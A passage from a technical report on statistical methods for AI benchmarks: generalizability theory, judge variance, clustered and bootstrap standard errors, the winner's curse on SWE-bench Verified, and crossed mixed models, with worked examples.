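The design with fewer ratings is more precise because it uses more tasks, and pupil × task is by far the largest variance component. A pupil who did well with the rocks often did badly with the lake water, and only more tasks can average this out. The judges were almost interchangeable, so a second and third rating of the same answer added little information. Going from 15 ratings to 10 raises the residual's contribution by 0.005, but doubling the tasks cuts the pupil × task contribution by 0.049. With five tasks, even an unlimited number of judges would raise the coefficient only to 0.75.

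Ten tasks with one judge are not necessarily cheaper, however. Each pupil would spend about two and a half hours on the test instead of an hour and a quarter, and someone would have to write five more tasks. An AI evaluator faces the same trade-off when a new task takes days to build and grading an answer again costs a few cents.

The components also show why agreement between judges is a poor guide to precision. If two judges score the same pupils on a single task, the correlation between their marks is roughly

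[σ²(p) + σ²(pt)] / [σ²(p) + σ²(pt) + σ²(pr) + σ²(ptr)]

where p stands for pupils, t for tasks and r for judges. For these data it is 0.84, which looks excellent. The generalizability coefficient for one task and one judge is only 0.32. The two figures differ because the correlation counts σ²(pt) as signal. Both judges see the same answer to the same task, so they agree about a pupil who happened to do well on it, though that pupil might do badly on the next. A benchmark whose judges agree closely can have the same weakness if it contains few items.

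Fixing the tasks has a similar effect. The pupil × task variance then counts as part of the universe score, which raises the coefficient for five tasks and three judges from 0.73 to 0.98.

Absolute error matters when the test has a pass mark. With eight tasks, one judge and a standard of 2 points, Brennan calculates that a pupil needs an average of at least 2.6 to be judged above the standard with 95% confidence, and 1.4 or less to be judged below it. Averages between those two values support neither conclusion at that confidence level. The same calculation would show how far a model's score must be from a safety threshold before the evaluator can be confident which side the model is on.

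D studies can also compare designs that classical formulas treat as equivalent. Brennan gives a hypothetical writing test with three questions and two judges, for which Eρ² is 0.74. The Spearman–Brown formula, the classical way to predict the reliability of a longer test, gives 0.85 for six questions. The D study gives 0.82, because extra questions don't reduce disagreement between the same two judges about particular people. If the test keeps three questions but uses a new pair of judges for each question, the coefficient rises from 0.74 to 0.76 with the same number of ratings, because the preferences of six judges average out instead of two.

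### Why AI evaluations need their own components

Brennan attributes the small judge components in the California test to clear scoring rules and well-trained judges, so one judge may not be enough for tests that lack them. Brennan also notes that studies from the 1910s found wide disagreement in teachers' marks for English and geometry.

AI judges can disagree widely too. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three AI models judge 141 responses from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated average rating, and item × judge interactions for another 16.7%. The wording of the judging prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. These percentages don't apply to the benchmark's rankings, where differences in the judges' general strictness cancel out.

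Rankings depend on σ²(mj), which was zero in California. If an evaluation has one judge and the number of items grows without limit, every term in σ²(δ) vanishes except this one, and the coefficient approaches

σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mj)]

When σ²(mj) is zero, the limit is 1, so a single judge could in principle rank pupils perfectly if the pupils attempted enough tasks. For MT-Bench, Anand estimated that the coefficient with one judge could not exceed 0.60, however many questions were used. That estimate came from a panel of nine judges that included an old model and a deliberately weak one. With only the six current models, the limit was 0.80. Both figures depend on which judges the evaluator would accept, as well as on MT-Bench.

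### Imprecise components and misleading coefficients

A D study is only as good as its components, and small samples estimate these badly. Shavelson and Webb call this problem the theory's "Achilles heel". They give a formula for the sampling variance of an estimated component:

Var(σ̂²) = (1/c²) × [sum of 2MS²/df over the mean squares used]

where c is the divisor in the estimate and df is the degrees of freedom of each mean square, which for a facet is its number of levels minus one. Applied to the exercise with 100 people, five questions and six judges, the formula gives these approximate standard errors:

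| Component | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Item | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Judge | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The study contains 3,000 scores but only five items and six judges, so the item and judge variance components could plausibly be close to zero or twice as large as estimated. Adding more people would hardly narrow these ranges.

AI evaluations often also have few objects of measurement. With ten models instead of 100 people and the same mean squares, the standard error of the first component, σ²(m), would rise from 0.03 to 0.10, against an estimate of 0.15. Both coefficients have this component in the numerator, so they would be very uncertain. The standard error of a difference does not involve σ²(m), so it is much more stable. In Anand's data, the interval for the smallest significant difference was about ±7% of its value, while the interval for the variance between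 systems exceeded 100%.

A facet with a single level is worse still, because its components cannot be estimated. Brennan calls this "the problem of one", according to NCME. An evaluation with one judge cannot separate that judge's favouritism from real differences between models, so the analysis counts σ²(mj) as signal and overestimates the coefficient.

Even a precisely estimated coefficient depends on how much the objects vary. Suppose a school gives the ten-task test to a selective class whose universe scores have a variance of 0.10 instead of 0.298. The error in each pupil's score is the same, but the coefficient falls from 0.82 to 0.61. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.60 for a measure of safety calibration, the only one below 0.80 in the study. The judges agreed well enough, but nearly all the AI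 models scored close to the maximum, so there was little variance between them. A low coefficient can therefore mean that the test is noisy or that the models are alike, and the reader needs the error variance to tell which.

Mixing old and new models in a study increases the share of score variance that comes from differences between systems. These differences made up 4.5% of the variance in MT-Bench scores across Anand's 42 systems, which ranged from 2024 models to the current frontier, and 2.8% among ten frontier models. Buyers usually choose between close competitors, so a coefficient calculated from the wider range would overstate how well the benchmark distinguishes the models they are considering.

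The theory also assumes that the objects being measured are a random sample from a population, which is doubtful for AI models. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, many of which are modified, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Treating these entries as independent overstates how precisely the data measure differences between models.

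None of these calculations can show that a test measures the right thing. Making the tasks more alike can raise a coefficient by reducing σ²(mi). A coding benchmark made up entirely of small variations on one bug would rank models very consistently, but only on their ability to fix that bug. Psychometricians call this the *reliability–validity paradox*.

Scores can also be consistent without being accurate when the tasks stay the same. Anand used AI judges on SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries with expert ratings. Going from ten articles and one judge to 50 articles and nine judges raised the generalizability coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96. The rank correlation with the experts' consensus rose only from 0.60 to 0.71, and the judges were little better than chance at picking the experts' top three systems. On the public chatbot benchmarks in the same study, answer length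 explained 13–17% of the variance between systems. If all the judges share a preference for long answers, its effect is counted in σ²(m), the component that is supposed to be signal, rather than as error.

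## Standard errors and bootstraps that respect clusters

Cluster-robust standard errors require much less than generalizability theory, which needs an estimate of every variance component. The analyst groups scores that may be related into clusters, and the formula allows any pattern of correlation within a cluster, provided that scores in different clusters are independent.

Miller gives this formula for the average of n scores, where sᵢ is the score on item i and s̄ is the average:

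SE²(clustered) = SE²(naive) + (1/n²) × [sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all ordered pairs of different items in the same cluster]

If a model passes two issues from one repository, both results are above its mean score, so the product of their deviations is positive and increases the clustered standard error. Two failures also increase it, while a pass and a failure reduce it. When results within a repository are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the clustered standard error is close to the naive one.

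By hand, it is quicker to add up the deviations in each cluster, square the totals, add the squares and divide by n². In this invented example, a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0.

| Repository | Issue | Model A | Model B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Q | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Model A averages 0.5, so its deviations are +0.5 for each pass and −0.5 for each failure. They add up to +1 in P, 0 in Q and −1 in R. The squares sum to 2, and √(2/36) is 0.236, or 23.6 percentage points. With every issue as its own cluster, the same method gives 20.4 points. (Miller's main formula gives 25.3 for the clustered error because its naive term divides by n − 1 instead of n. The difference is negligible in a benchmark of normal size.)

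The effect can be much larger on real benchmarks, as with the threefold increase on DROP. Miller therefore thinks the intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading tests are too narrow. Some of Meta's other intervals were probably too wide, because Meta applied the pass/fail formula to partial-credit scores, which vary less than pass/fail scores with the same average.

### Paired differences

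To compare two models on the same items, the analyst applies these formulas to the differences dᵢ between their scores:

SE²(paired) = (variance of the dᵢ) / n

SE²(paired and clustered) = (1/n²) × [sum over clusters of (total of dᵢ − d̄ in the cluster)²]

In the invented example, A leads by 33.3 points. Combining the two models' separate standard errors gives a standard error of 25.5 points for the difference, and pairing reduces this to 19.2. Clustering then raises it to 27.2 because A's whole lead comes from repository P.

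If both models' scores have the same variance and a correlation of r, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − r. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but the formula in the same paper gives a half.) Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 for frontier models, and over that range pairing makes the standard error 16% to 45% smaller.

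Miller also gives an invented comparison on MGSM in which one model leads by 2.7 points. If we treat the 2,500 questions as independent and the two models' scores as unpaired, the standard error of the lead is 1.3 points, and the lead looks significant. Accounting for clustering raises the standard error to 2.2 points, and also accounting for pairing lowers it to 1.7. The lead is then only 1.6 standard errors from zero.

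### Two crossed groupings

Scores often share more than one source. When the groupings are nested, as issues are in repositories, clustering by the outer one is enough, because two scores from the same issue also come from the same repository. Judges and items are crossed, so neither grouping contains the other. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering* (a different Miller), combine three one-way calculations, where V is a squared standard error:

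V(two-way) = V(by item) + V(by judge) − V(by item and judge together)

Pairs of scores that share an item contribute to the first term, and pairs that share a judge contribute to the second. Pairs that share both are counted twice, so the third term subtracts them once. When each judge scores each output once, the only pairs that share both are each score paired with itself.

The first invented table in this report had four issues and two judges. Judge 1 always scored A one point above B, and judge 2 always scored A one point below B, so the eight differences were four +1s and four −1s, which average zero.

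| Clustering | V | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| By issue | 0 | 0 |
| By judge | (4² + 4²)/64 = 0.5 | 0.71 |
| By issue and judge together | 8/64 = 0.125 | 0.35 |
| Two-way | 0 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375 | 0.61 |

Clustering by issue gives a standard error of zero because the judges cancel each other out on every issue. That is reasonable if only these two judges matter, since they would presumably produce a tie on new issues too. For a claim about other judges, the two-way standard error is more accurate, though two judges are far too few to estimate it well.

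The subtraction can also make the variance negative. Suppose two judges compare A and B on two issues. Judge 1 prefers A by one point on issue 1 and B by one point on issue 2, and judge 2 has the opposite preferences. The differences cancel within each issue and within each judge, so both one-way variances are zero, and the two-way variance is 0 + 0 − 4/16, or −0.25. Cameron and colleagues found that negative variances were infrequent and occurred mainly when there were very few clusters and no real need to cluster in two dimensions. Their fallback is the larger of the two one-way standard errors, but in this example that is also zero, so a usable standard error would require more issues and judges.

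Leaving the subtracted term out of the two-way variance keeps the estimate positive but can double it. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2024), in *Jackknife Inference with Two-Way Clustering*, show that it doubles when the scores are independent, because all three terms then estimate the same quantity. They propose computing the two-way standard error and both one-way standard errors, then using the largest. Using the largest also guards against a two-way variance that is positive but misleadingly close to zero.

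### Resampling whole clusters

These formulas work for averages and differences, but there is no simple formula for the uncertainty in a model's rank. A *bootstrap* can handle almost any statistic, because it imitates repeating the evaluation by drawing new data sets from the existing one. The ordinary bootstrap draws individual scores, which breaks up the clusters. The *cluster bootstrap* draws whole clusters. For SWE-bench Verified the steps are:

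1. Draw 12 repositories at random with replacement, so that some come up more than once and others not at all.
2. Take all the issues from each repository drawn, with every model's results on them. A repository that comes up twice contributes its issues twice.
3. Compute the score, difference or ranking from this new data set.
4. Repeat thousands of times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error, and the middle 95% of them form a confidence interval.

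For model A's six scores, this gives 23.6 points, the same as the formula. When clusters differ in size, the resamples can vary greatly. In SWE-bench Verified, 35% of resamples leave out Django, which supplies almost half of the issues.

A *hierarchical bootstrap* continues down the levels. After drawing a repository, it draws issues from within that repository, and then runs from within each issue. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses one for its estimates of how long a task models can complete. The method tends to overstate the error. Suppose there are G clusters of m items, with variance τ² between the clusters' true averages and σ² within clusters. With reasonably large G and m, the results are

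True variance of the mean = τ²/G + σ²/(Gm)

Average hierarchical bootstrap variance ≈ τ²/G + 2σ²/(Gm)

A repository's observed average already reflects chance variation in which issues it contains, so resampling issues within the repository counts that variation twice. This overstates the variance, but only slightly if clusters are large and differ substantially from one another.

An analyst can also skip levels when resampling, which changes what the estimated error covers. Resampling issues within each of the 12 repositories, but not the repositories themselves, treats the repositories as fixed. Resampling only the runs gives the error in benchmark accuracy.

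Crossed facets need another method. If four judges score every item, a bootstrap that draws only items keeps the same four judges every time. Art Owen's *The Pigeonhole Bootstrap* (2007) draws items and judges separately. If an item comes up twice and a judge three times, that judge's score for that item counts six times. For one model's average over n(i) items and n(j) judges, with σ²(ij) standing for everything specific to a single score, the variances are

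True variance = σ²(i)/n(i) + σ²(j)/n(j) + σ²(ij)/[n(i)n(j)]

Average pigeonhole variance ≈ σ²(i)/n(i) + σ²(j)/n(j) + 3σ²(ij)/[n(i)n(j)]

The last component counts three times because it enters through the draw of items, the draw of judges and the combination of the two. Peter McCullagh had already proved in *Resampling and Exchangeable Arrays* (2000) that no bootstrap can be exactly right for crossed random facets. Owen's bootstrap tends to make intervals too wide, but with many items and judges the excess is usually negligible because σ²(ij) is divided by the total number of scores.

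### Too few clusters

All these methods use the clusters in the data to estimate how much clusters vary, and with few clusters they usually underestimate it. The clustered formula measures deviations from the sample average, but each cluster pulls that average towards itself, so the deviations tend to be too small. With G clusters of equal size, the estimated variance is on average only (G − 1)/G of the true variance. With one cluster, the deviations add up to zero, so the standard error is zero.

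Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the cluster bootstrap on public results from 129 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Qiu repeatedly drew 40 of the 500 tasks, computed a 95% interval from them and checked whether it contained the submission's score on all 500.

| Repositories × tasks from each | How often the 95% interval was right |
|---|---|
| 8 × 5 | 91% |
| 4 × 10 | 82% |
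| 2 × 20 | 53% |
| 1 × 40 | 0% |

With a single repository, an interval that ignored clustering contained the true value 83% of the time, so the correction was far worse than ignoring clustering. The cluster bootstrap did better on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each maths problem from a template. With 100 problems from ten templates, its intervals contained the true value 85% of the time, compared with 51% for intervals that ignored the templates. Templates accounted for about three-quarters of the variance, so ignoring them did much more harm than ignoring the repository.

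Repositories accounted for far less. The median intraclass correlation in Qiu's SWE-bench data was 0.034, and half of the submissions had values between 0.024 and 0.049, so the 0.05 suggested earlier was a little high. With 0.034, the interval for the leaders' 79.2% is ±8.2 points instead of ±9.7. But all 129 submissions attempted the same 12 repositories, so we can't tell from the data how different another dozen would be.

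Unequal clusters make the underestimate worse, because a large cluster pulls the average towards its own mean. With SWE-bench Verified's repository sizes and a correlation of 0.034, the clustered formula would give on average only about 51% of the true variance. Statistical software usually multiplies the result by G/(G − 1), which is 12/11 for 12 repositories and raises it to 56%. The standard error would still be about 25% too small.

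The *cluster jackknife*, which MacKinnon and colleagues recommend, largely removes this bias. It recomputes the average with each cluster left out in turn:

V(jackknife) = [(G − 1)/G] × [sum over clusters of (average without the cluster − overall average)²]

Under the same assumptions, this would overestimate the variance by about 13% and the standard error by about 6%. But more than three-quarters of the estimate would come from leaving out Django, so it would still be very imprecise.

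When a standard error is imprecise, the confidence interval needs a multiplier larger than 1.96. The multiplier usually comes from the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives 2.20 for 12 clusters and 4.30 for three. With two-way clustering, G is conventionally the number of clusters in the smaller grouping, so the multiplier for a panel of three judges is 4.30 however many items they score. For model A in the invented example, the G/(G − 1) correction raises the standard error to 28.9 points and the interval becomes 50% ± 124 points, so three repositories are too few to generalize from.

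Another remedy is the *wild cluster bootstrap*. To test whether two models differ, it keeps every cluster but randomly reverses the sign of each cluster's total difference, since either sign would be about equally likely if the models were equally good. After each round of reversals, the analyst recomputes the overall difference and divides it by its clustered standard error. The p-value is the share of rounds with a result at least as extreme as the real one. With five clusters there are only 32 patterns of signs, and reversing every sign in the real data gives an equally extreme result, so the p-value can't fall below 2/32, or 6.25%. Some versions multiply each cluster's total by one of six values, chosen at random, instead of by +1 or −1, which gives many more patterns.

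In *Same Model, Different Harness*, all six repositories that showed a difference favoured the treatment. If the signs were random, all six would agree in 2 of 64 cases, giving a p-value of about 3%. The interval from resampling repositories makes the evidence look much stronger. It stayed far above zero, but no resample could have favoured the control because no repository did.

Information from outside the evaluation can also improve the intervals. Qiu estimated the intraclass correlation from ten other submissions and widened the naive intervals by the square root of the design effect. The widened intervals contained the true value 94–95% of the time in all four designs, even with one repository. The method worked less well when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, with coverage of only 76% for ten GSM-Symbolic templates.

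### Small benchmarks

Confidence intervals can be unreliable on small benchmarks even without clusters. The multiplier of 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions with known true pass rates. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. Intervals from the ordinary bootstrap also contained the true rate less than 95% of the time.

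Extreme scores show the problem most clearly. If a model passes all 20 tasks, √(p(1 − p)/n) is zero and the interval is 100% ± 0, as if another task could not possibly defeat it. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which consists of all the true pass rates that would be compatible with the observed score:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 20 passes out of 20, the interval runs from 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that initially treats all pass rates as equally likely is almost the same, from 84% to 99.9%.

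The Wilson interval assumes independent questions. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions, Miller's clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow on small benchmarks. Of the methods tested, only a Bayesian model with a separate pass rate for each cluster had the right coverage at every size. That model had an advantage because its starting assumptions matched the process that generated the data. When the team varied that process in further tests, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the CLT ones. The clustered comparison did not include the wild cluster bootstrap, so it doesn't show that a small clustered benchmark requires a Bayesian analysis.

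### The winner's curse on SWE-bench Verified

Leaderboards add another source of error, called the *winner's curse*. When many models of similar ability attempt the same tasks, the highest score is probably due partly to luck, so it tends to overstate the model's ability. An ordinary standard error does not correct this bias, because the bias comes from picking the highest score.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the bias on a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified with 173 entries. They drew 268 of the 500 tasks with replacement, ranked all the entries on those tasks and measured how far the winner's score on the draw exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They averaged this excess over 5,000 draws and multiplied it by √(268/500), because luck affects scores more in a smaller draw. They drew fewer than 500 tasks because the ordinary bootstrap treats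 small observed gaps between models as real, and the extra noise in smaller draws reduces the effect of those gaps on which entry wins.

Xu and colleagues estimated that the first-place score was inflated by 1.12 points. Two entries tied for first, so the team averaged the adjustments for first and second place, which lowered both scores by 0.9 points, from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score on the leaderboard rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. To check the adjustment, the team chose winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment reduced the average overstatement from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

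Xu and colleagues used the same draws to measure how uncertain the ranking is. They took the middle 80% of each entry's ranks and put entries in the same tier if their ranges all shared at least one rank. The top tier contained 13 entries. They then tested whether repositories changed the results.

| Resampling scheme | Scale of the noise | Adjustment for first place | Entries in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|
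| Pooled: draw tasks from the whole benchmark | 268 tasks | 1.12 points | 13 |
| Stratified: draw tasks within each repository | 268 tasks | 1.20 points | 12 |
| Clustered: wild bootstrap by repository | 500 tasks | 1.16 points | 4 |

Clustering seems to leave the winner's inflation unchanged but make the ranking much more certain. The added certainty is surprising, since correlated tasks provide less information than independent ones. It may come from the difference in scale.

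In the pooled scheme, the standard deviation of the gap between two entries is √(500/268), or 1.37, times their paired standard error. In the clustered scheme, it equals their paired, clustered standard error. Xu and colleagues rescale the winner's adjustment to allow for the smaller draws, but they do not rescale the ranks. The clustered scheme therefore swaps two entries less often than the pooled scheme does, unless clustering multiplies the estimated variance of their difference by more than 500/268, or 1.87.

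With 12 unequal repositories, even a strong clustering effect might not reach that threshold. Suppose the differences between two entries have an intraclass correlation of 0.01. With these repository sizes, clustering would multiply the true variance by 2.3, but the clustered formula would on average multiply the estimated variance by only 1.3. The leading tier could then shrink despite the larger true variance.

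The comparison that shows a stable adjustment also mixes draws of different sizes. In the pooled scheme, the adjustment falls as the draws get larger, from 1.91 points with 12 tasks to 1.12 with 268. In simulations modelled on the same leaderboard, the average adjustment was 0.95 points when drawing the full number of tasks and 1.20 with the smaller draws. A full-sized pooled bootstrap of the real leaderboard would therefore probably give less than 1.12 points. If so, clustering increased the adjustment, and the change in draw size hid the increase.

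On one other benchmark, Tau2 Telecom, clustering made first place less certain despite the smaller noise scale. The benchmark simulates customer-service requests in three categories. Clustering by category raised the winner's adjustment from 0.18 to 1.05 points and reduced the leader's share of first places from 94.3% to 75.5%, although three clusters are too few for either figure to be reliable. A fair test on SWE-bench Verified would run the pooled and clustered schemes at the same scale. Until then, the smaller tier is not good evidence that only four entries are contending for first place.

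## Crossed mixed models for pass rates and ratings

Clustered standard errors account for shared repositories and judges but don't estimate how much variance each source contributes. A *crossed mixed model* estimates these contributions in a single regression, with *fixed effects* for the AI models being compared and *random effects* for sampled facets such as issues and judges. Variance components can also be calculated from mean squares, but that method works best with numerical scores and complete data. A mixed model can handle pass/fail results, missing scores and repositories of unequal size.

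### Building the regression one term at a time

A pass rate p can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the regression predicts its *logit*, ln[p/(1 − p)], which has no limits. A pass rate of 50% is 0 logits, 73% is 1 and 88% is 2.

Suppose models A and B each write one patch for each of 100 issues, ten from each of ten repositories, and four judges each approve or reject every patch. The simplest regression has one term, the model's own ability:

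logit P(pass) = β(m)

This treats all 800 verdicts as independent. Adding u(i) gives each issue its own difficulty, u(r) lets all the issues in a repository be harder or easier together, and u(j) lets a judge be strict. These effects are the same for A and B. Interactions allow for effects that differ between them: a model may suit an issue, u(mi), or a repository, u(mr), and a judge may favour a model, u(mj). The full regression is

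logit P(pass) = β(m) + u(i) + u(r) + u(j) + u(mi) + u(mr) + u(mj)

Each u comes from a normal distribution with mean zero, and the regression estimates the variance of that distribution. In lme4, a widely used package for the statistical language R, the formula is

```
pass ~ model + (1 | issue) + (1 | repo) + (1 | judge)
     + (1 | model:issue) + (1 | model:repo) + (1 | model:judge)
```

The term `(1 | judge)` gives each judge a separate random effect, and the colon in `model:judge` gives one to each combination of model and judge. Each issue needs a unique label, because the software will treat "issue 1" in two repositories as the same issue.

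As in a G study, separating u(mi) from chance variation between runs requires several runs per issue. Here it also requires an extra term, `(1 | model:issue:run)`. If a test suite grades only one run per model and issue, the analyst should leave out u(mi), because the ordinary chance variation in a pass/fail result already includes it.

### Which terms widen the interval

In a comparison of A and B, u(i), u(r) and u(j) largely cancel, but the interactions do not. With N verdicts per model and v for the average of p(1 − p), the variance of the estimated difference in logits is roughly

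Var(A − B) ≈ 2 × [σ²(mi)/n(i) + σ²(mr)/n(r) + σ²(mj)/n(j) + 1/(Nv)]

The table applies this to hypothetical variances, with v at about 0.145.

| Source | Variance | Number of levels | Contribution to Var(A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model × issue | 1.00 | 100 issues | 0.020 |
| Model × repository | 0.16 | 10 repositories | 0.032 |
| Model × judge | 0.09 | 4 judges | 0.045 |
| Chance in single verdicts | | 400 verdicts per model | 0.035 |

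The model × judge interaction has the smallest variance but contributes the most, because it is averaged over only four judges. The total variance is 0.132, so the standard error is 0.36 logits. If A leads by 0.5 logits, the 95% interval runs from −0.21 to 1.21. A regression without the interactions would count only the last row and give an interval of about 0.14 to 0.86, so the lead would look significant.

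### Random slopes

Psycholinguists have debated these interactions for years, usually calling them *random slopes*. In an experiment comparing reading speeds in two conditions, a random intercept for each participant allows some people to read faster than others, and a random slope allows the difference between conditions to vary from person to person. In an AI evaluation, the two conditions are models A and B, and a judge's random slope is that judge's extra generosity to A compared with B. The formula `(1 + model | judge)` includes both effects. It also allows a judge's severity to be correlated with the judge's favouritism, which `(1 | judge) + (1 | model:judge)` does not.

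Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) showed in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items* how to include participants and words in one regression. This gave researchers a more flexible answer to Clark's language-as-fixed-effect fallacy than min F′, but many included only random intercepts. Barr, Levy, Scheepers and Tily (2013) warned in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* that this often produces false positives, because it assumes the effect is the same for every participant and word. They recommended including every random slope the design allows.

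The same mistake is easy to make with AI models. In the earlier invented example, model A usually passed items 3 and 4 and B never did. Without a model × item term, a regression treats that pattern as random variation between runs, so extra runs would make A's lead look more and more certain. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) provides a short R template with only random intercepts. The text advises adding random slopes where the condition varies within sessions or items, but someone who copies only the code will miss this.

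Interactions can be large in real evaluations. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) fitted a Bayesian regression to the scores of seven open-weight models on multilingual benchmarks. On reasoning tasks, the model × benchmark interaction accounted for 46.3% of the variance, more than the overall differences between models. On language-understanding tasks, overall differences between models accounted for 66.7%. The UK AI Security Institute proposes estimating models' scores and AI judges' biases in the same regression. One such bias, a judge's tendency to favour outputs from its own model family, is a model × judge interaction.

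*How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes*, a study of eye movements, summarizes the objections to including every slope. When a slope's true variance is very small, including it can greatly reduce the chance of detecting a real effect. Complex designs may also require estimating more variances and correlations than the data can support. A reasonable compromise for evaluations is to keep the slopes for the comparison of interest, here the model interactions, and to simplify the other terms first.

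### Estimating the effects

The standard method for numerical ratings is *restricted maximum likelihood* (REML). Ordinary maximum likelihood chooses the parameter values that make the observed scores most probable, but it underestimates variances because it treats estimated averages as the true ones. With five scores and an unknown mean, it divides the sum of squared deviations by 5 instead of 4. REML avoids this by using only the part of the data that does not depend on the fixed effects. In a balanced design, it gives the same variance components as the mean-square method if none of those components is negative.

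Models of pass/fail data are harder to fit because the likelihood is an average over the possible values of the random effects, and this average has no exact formula. The *Laplace approximation* replaces the function inside the average with a bell curve around its peak. *Adaptive quadrature* evaluates the function at several points, which is slower but more accurate.

*A Comparison of R Packages for Estimating Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (Li and Signorelli, 2026) tested seven packages on 24 simulated scenarios with 1,000 data sets each. Laplace fits converged less often than quadrature fits and had more bias, especially in the variance components. lme4 offers quadrature only for models with a single random effect, so a crossed model in lme4 has to use Laplace. The simulations had one grouping factor with 50 to 200 clusters, and a crossed design with four judges is probably harder to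 estimate.

*Bayesian sampling* starts from a *prior*, a distribution that describes which parameter values are plausible before seeing the data. An algorithm then generates thousands of complete sets of parameter values, and sets that fit both the prior and the data appear more often. The middle 95% of the values for A − B form an interval, and the share above zero is the probability that A is better. The analyst usually runs several independent sequences, or *chains*, and checks that they agree, often with R̂, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and should be very close to 1.

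Both approaches use *partial pooling*, which pulls the estimate for each repository towards the overall average. The pull is strongest for repositories with few issues. For numerical data, the weight on a repository's own average is

w = nρ / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where n is its number of issues and ρ the intraclass correlation. At the 0.034 that Qiu found for SWE-bench Verified, Django's 231 issues get a weight of 0.89 and Flask's single issue gets 0.034. If a model with an overall pass rate of 79.2% failed the Flask issue, its raw pass rate on Flask would be 0% but its pooled estimate would be 76.5%. That is a much more sensible forecast for the next Flask issue, although it would be too optimistic if Flask really were unusually hard.

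### From logits to percentage points

Logistic regression has no separate residual variance to estimate. We can imagine that each attempt has a hidden propensity to pass, which is the sum of the effects in the formula and random noise, and that it passes if this sum is above zero. The noise always has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29.

Suppose the other variances in the example are 2.50 for issues, 0.15 for repositories and 0.10 for judges. All six random effects then add up to 4.00. For one model's patches on two issues from the same repository, scored by different judges, the intraclass correlation of the hidden propensity is

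[σ²(r) + σ²(mr)] / (4.00 + 3.29) = 0.31/7.29 = 0.04

The correlation between the actual pass/fail results is only about 0.03. Design effects for pass rates need this lower figure.

Because π²/3 is fixed, effects in logits also depend on which other terms the regression includes. Suppose that, on an average issue with an average judge, A is at 1.0 logits and B at 0.5. Their pass rates are then 73% and 62%, a lead of 11 points for A. But many issues are so easy or so hard that both models get the same result, so A's average lead across all issues is smaller. To find it, the analyst draws values for the random effects, converts each model's logit to a probability, and averages over many draws. This gives 64.8% for A and 57.5% for B, a lead of about 7 points. A regression without random effects, fitted to the same data, would give a difference of 0.31 logits instead of 0.5. Percentage points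 are therefore safer for comparing studies. To get an interval in points, the analyst repeats the conversion for every set of parameter values from the Bayesian sampler.

### Ratings with ordered levels

Judges often choose from a few ordered levels, such as incorrect, partially correct and correct. An *ordinal* mixed model predicts the odds of reaching at least level c:

logit P(rating ≥ c) = β(m) + u(i) + u(j) + … − θ(c)

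Each θ(c) is a threshold between adjacent rating levels, so three levels need two thresholds. The model assumes that a better AI model or a more lenient judge changes the odds by the same factor at every threshold. For scales with many levels, analysts often treat the ratings as ordinary numbers and fit the model with REML, so the effects are in rating points.

In *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, Kuhn and Couch (2025) analysed three-level ratings of three models on 25 R programming tasks, with three runs per task. By maximum likelihood, Claude 4 Sonnet was 0.548 logits better than GPT-4.1, with a p-value of 0.156. The Bayesian estimate was 0.552, with a 92.1% probability that Claude was better. The p-value and the probability express nearly the same evidence, since 1 − 0.156/2 is 92.2%. Both come from a formula with a random intercept for each task but no model × task interaction, so 92.1%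 is probably too high as a claim about R tasks in general. Kuhn and Couch could have estimated the interaction because they had three runs per task.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Keller and colleagues compared mixed models with simpler formulas on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. In the results NIST shows for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, three estimates of generalized accuracy were similar but had different intervals. The ordinary formula for an average gave the widest intervals, an estimate that used several runs per question gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. In simulations with a known true accuracy, the mixed model's estimates were correct.

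The extra runs add data, which narrows the interval. The mixed model narrows it further by making assumptions, for instance about how question difficulty is distributed. NIST says this advantage depends on the model being well specified. Nobody knows the true generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, so the real data can't show whether the narrowest intervals contain it often enough.

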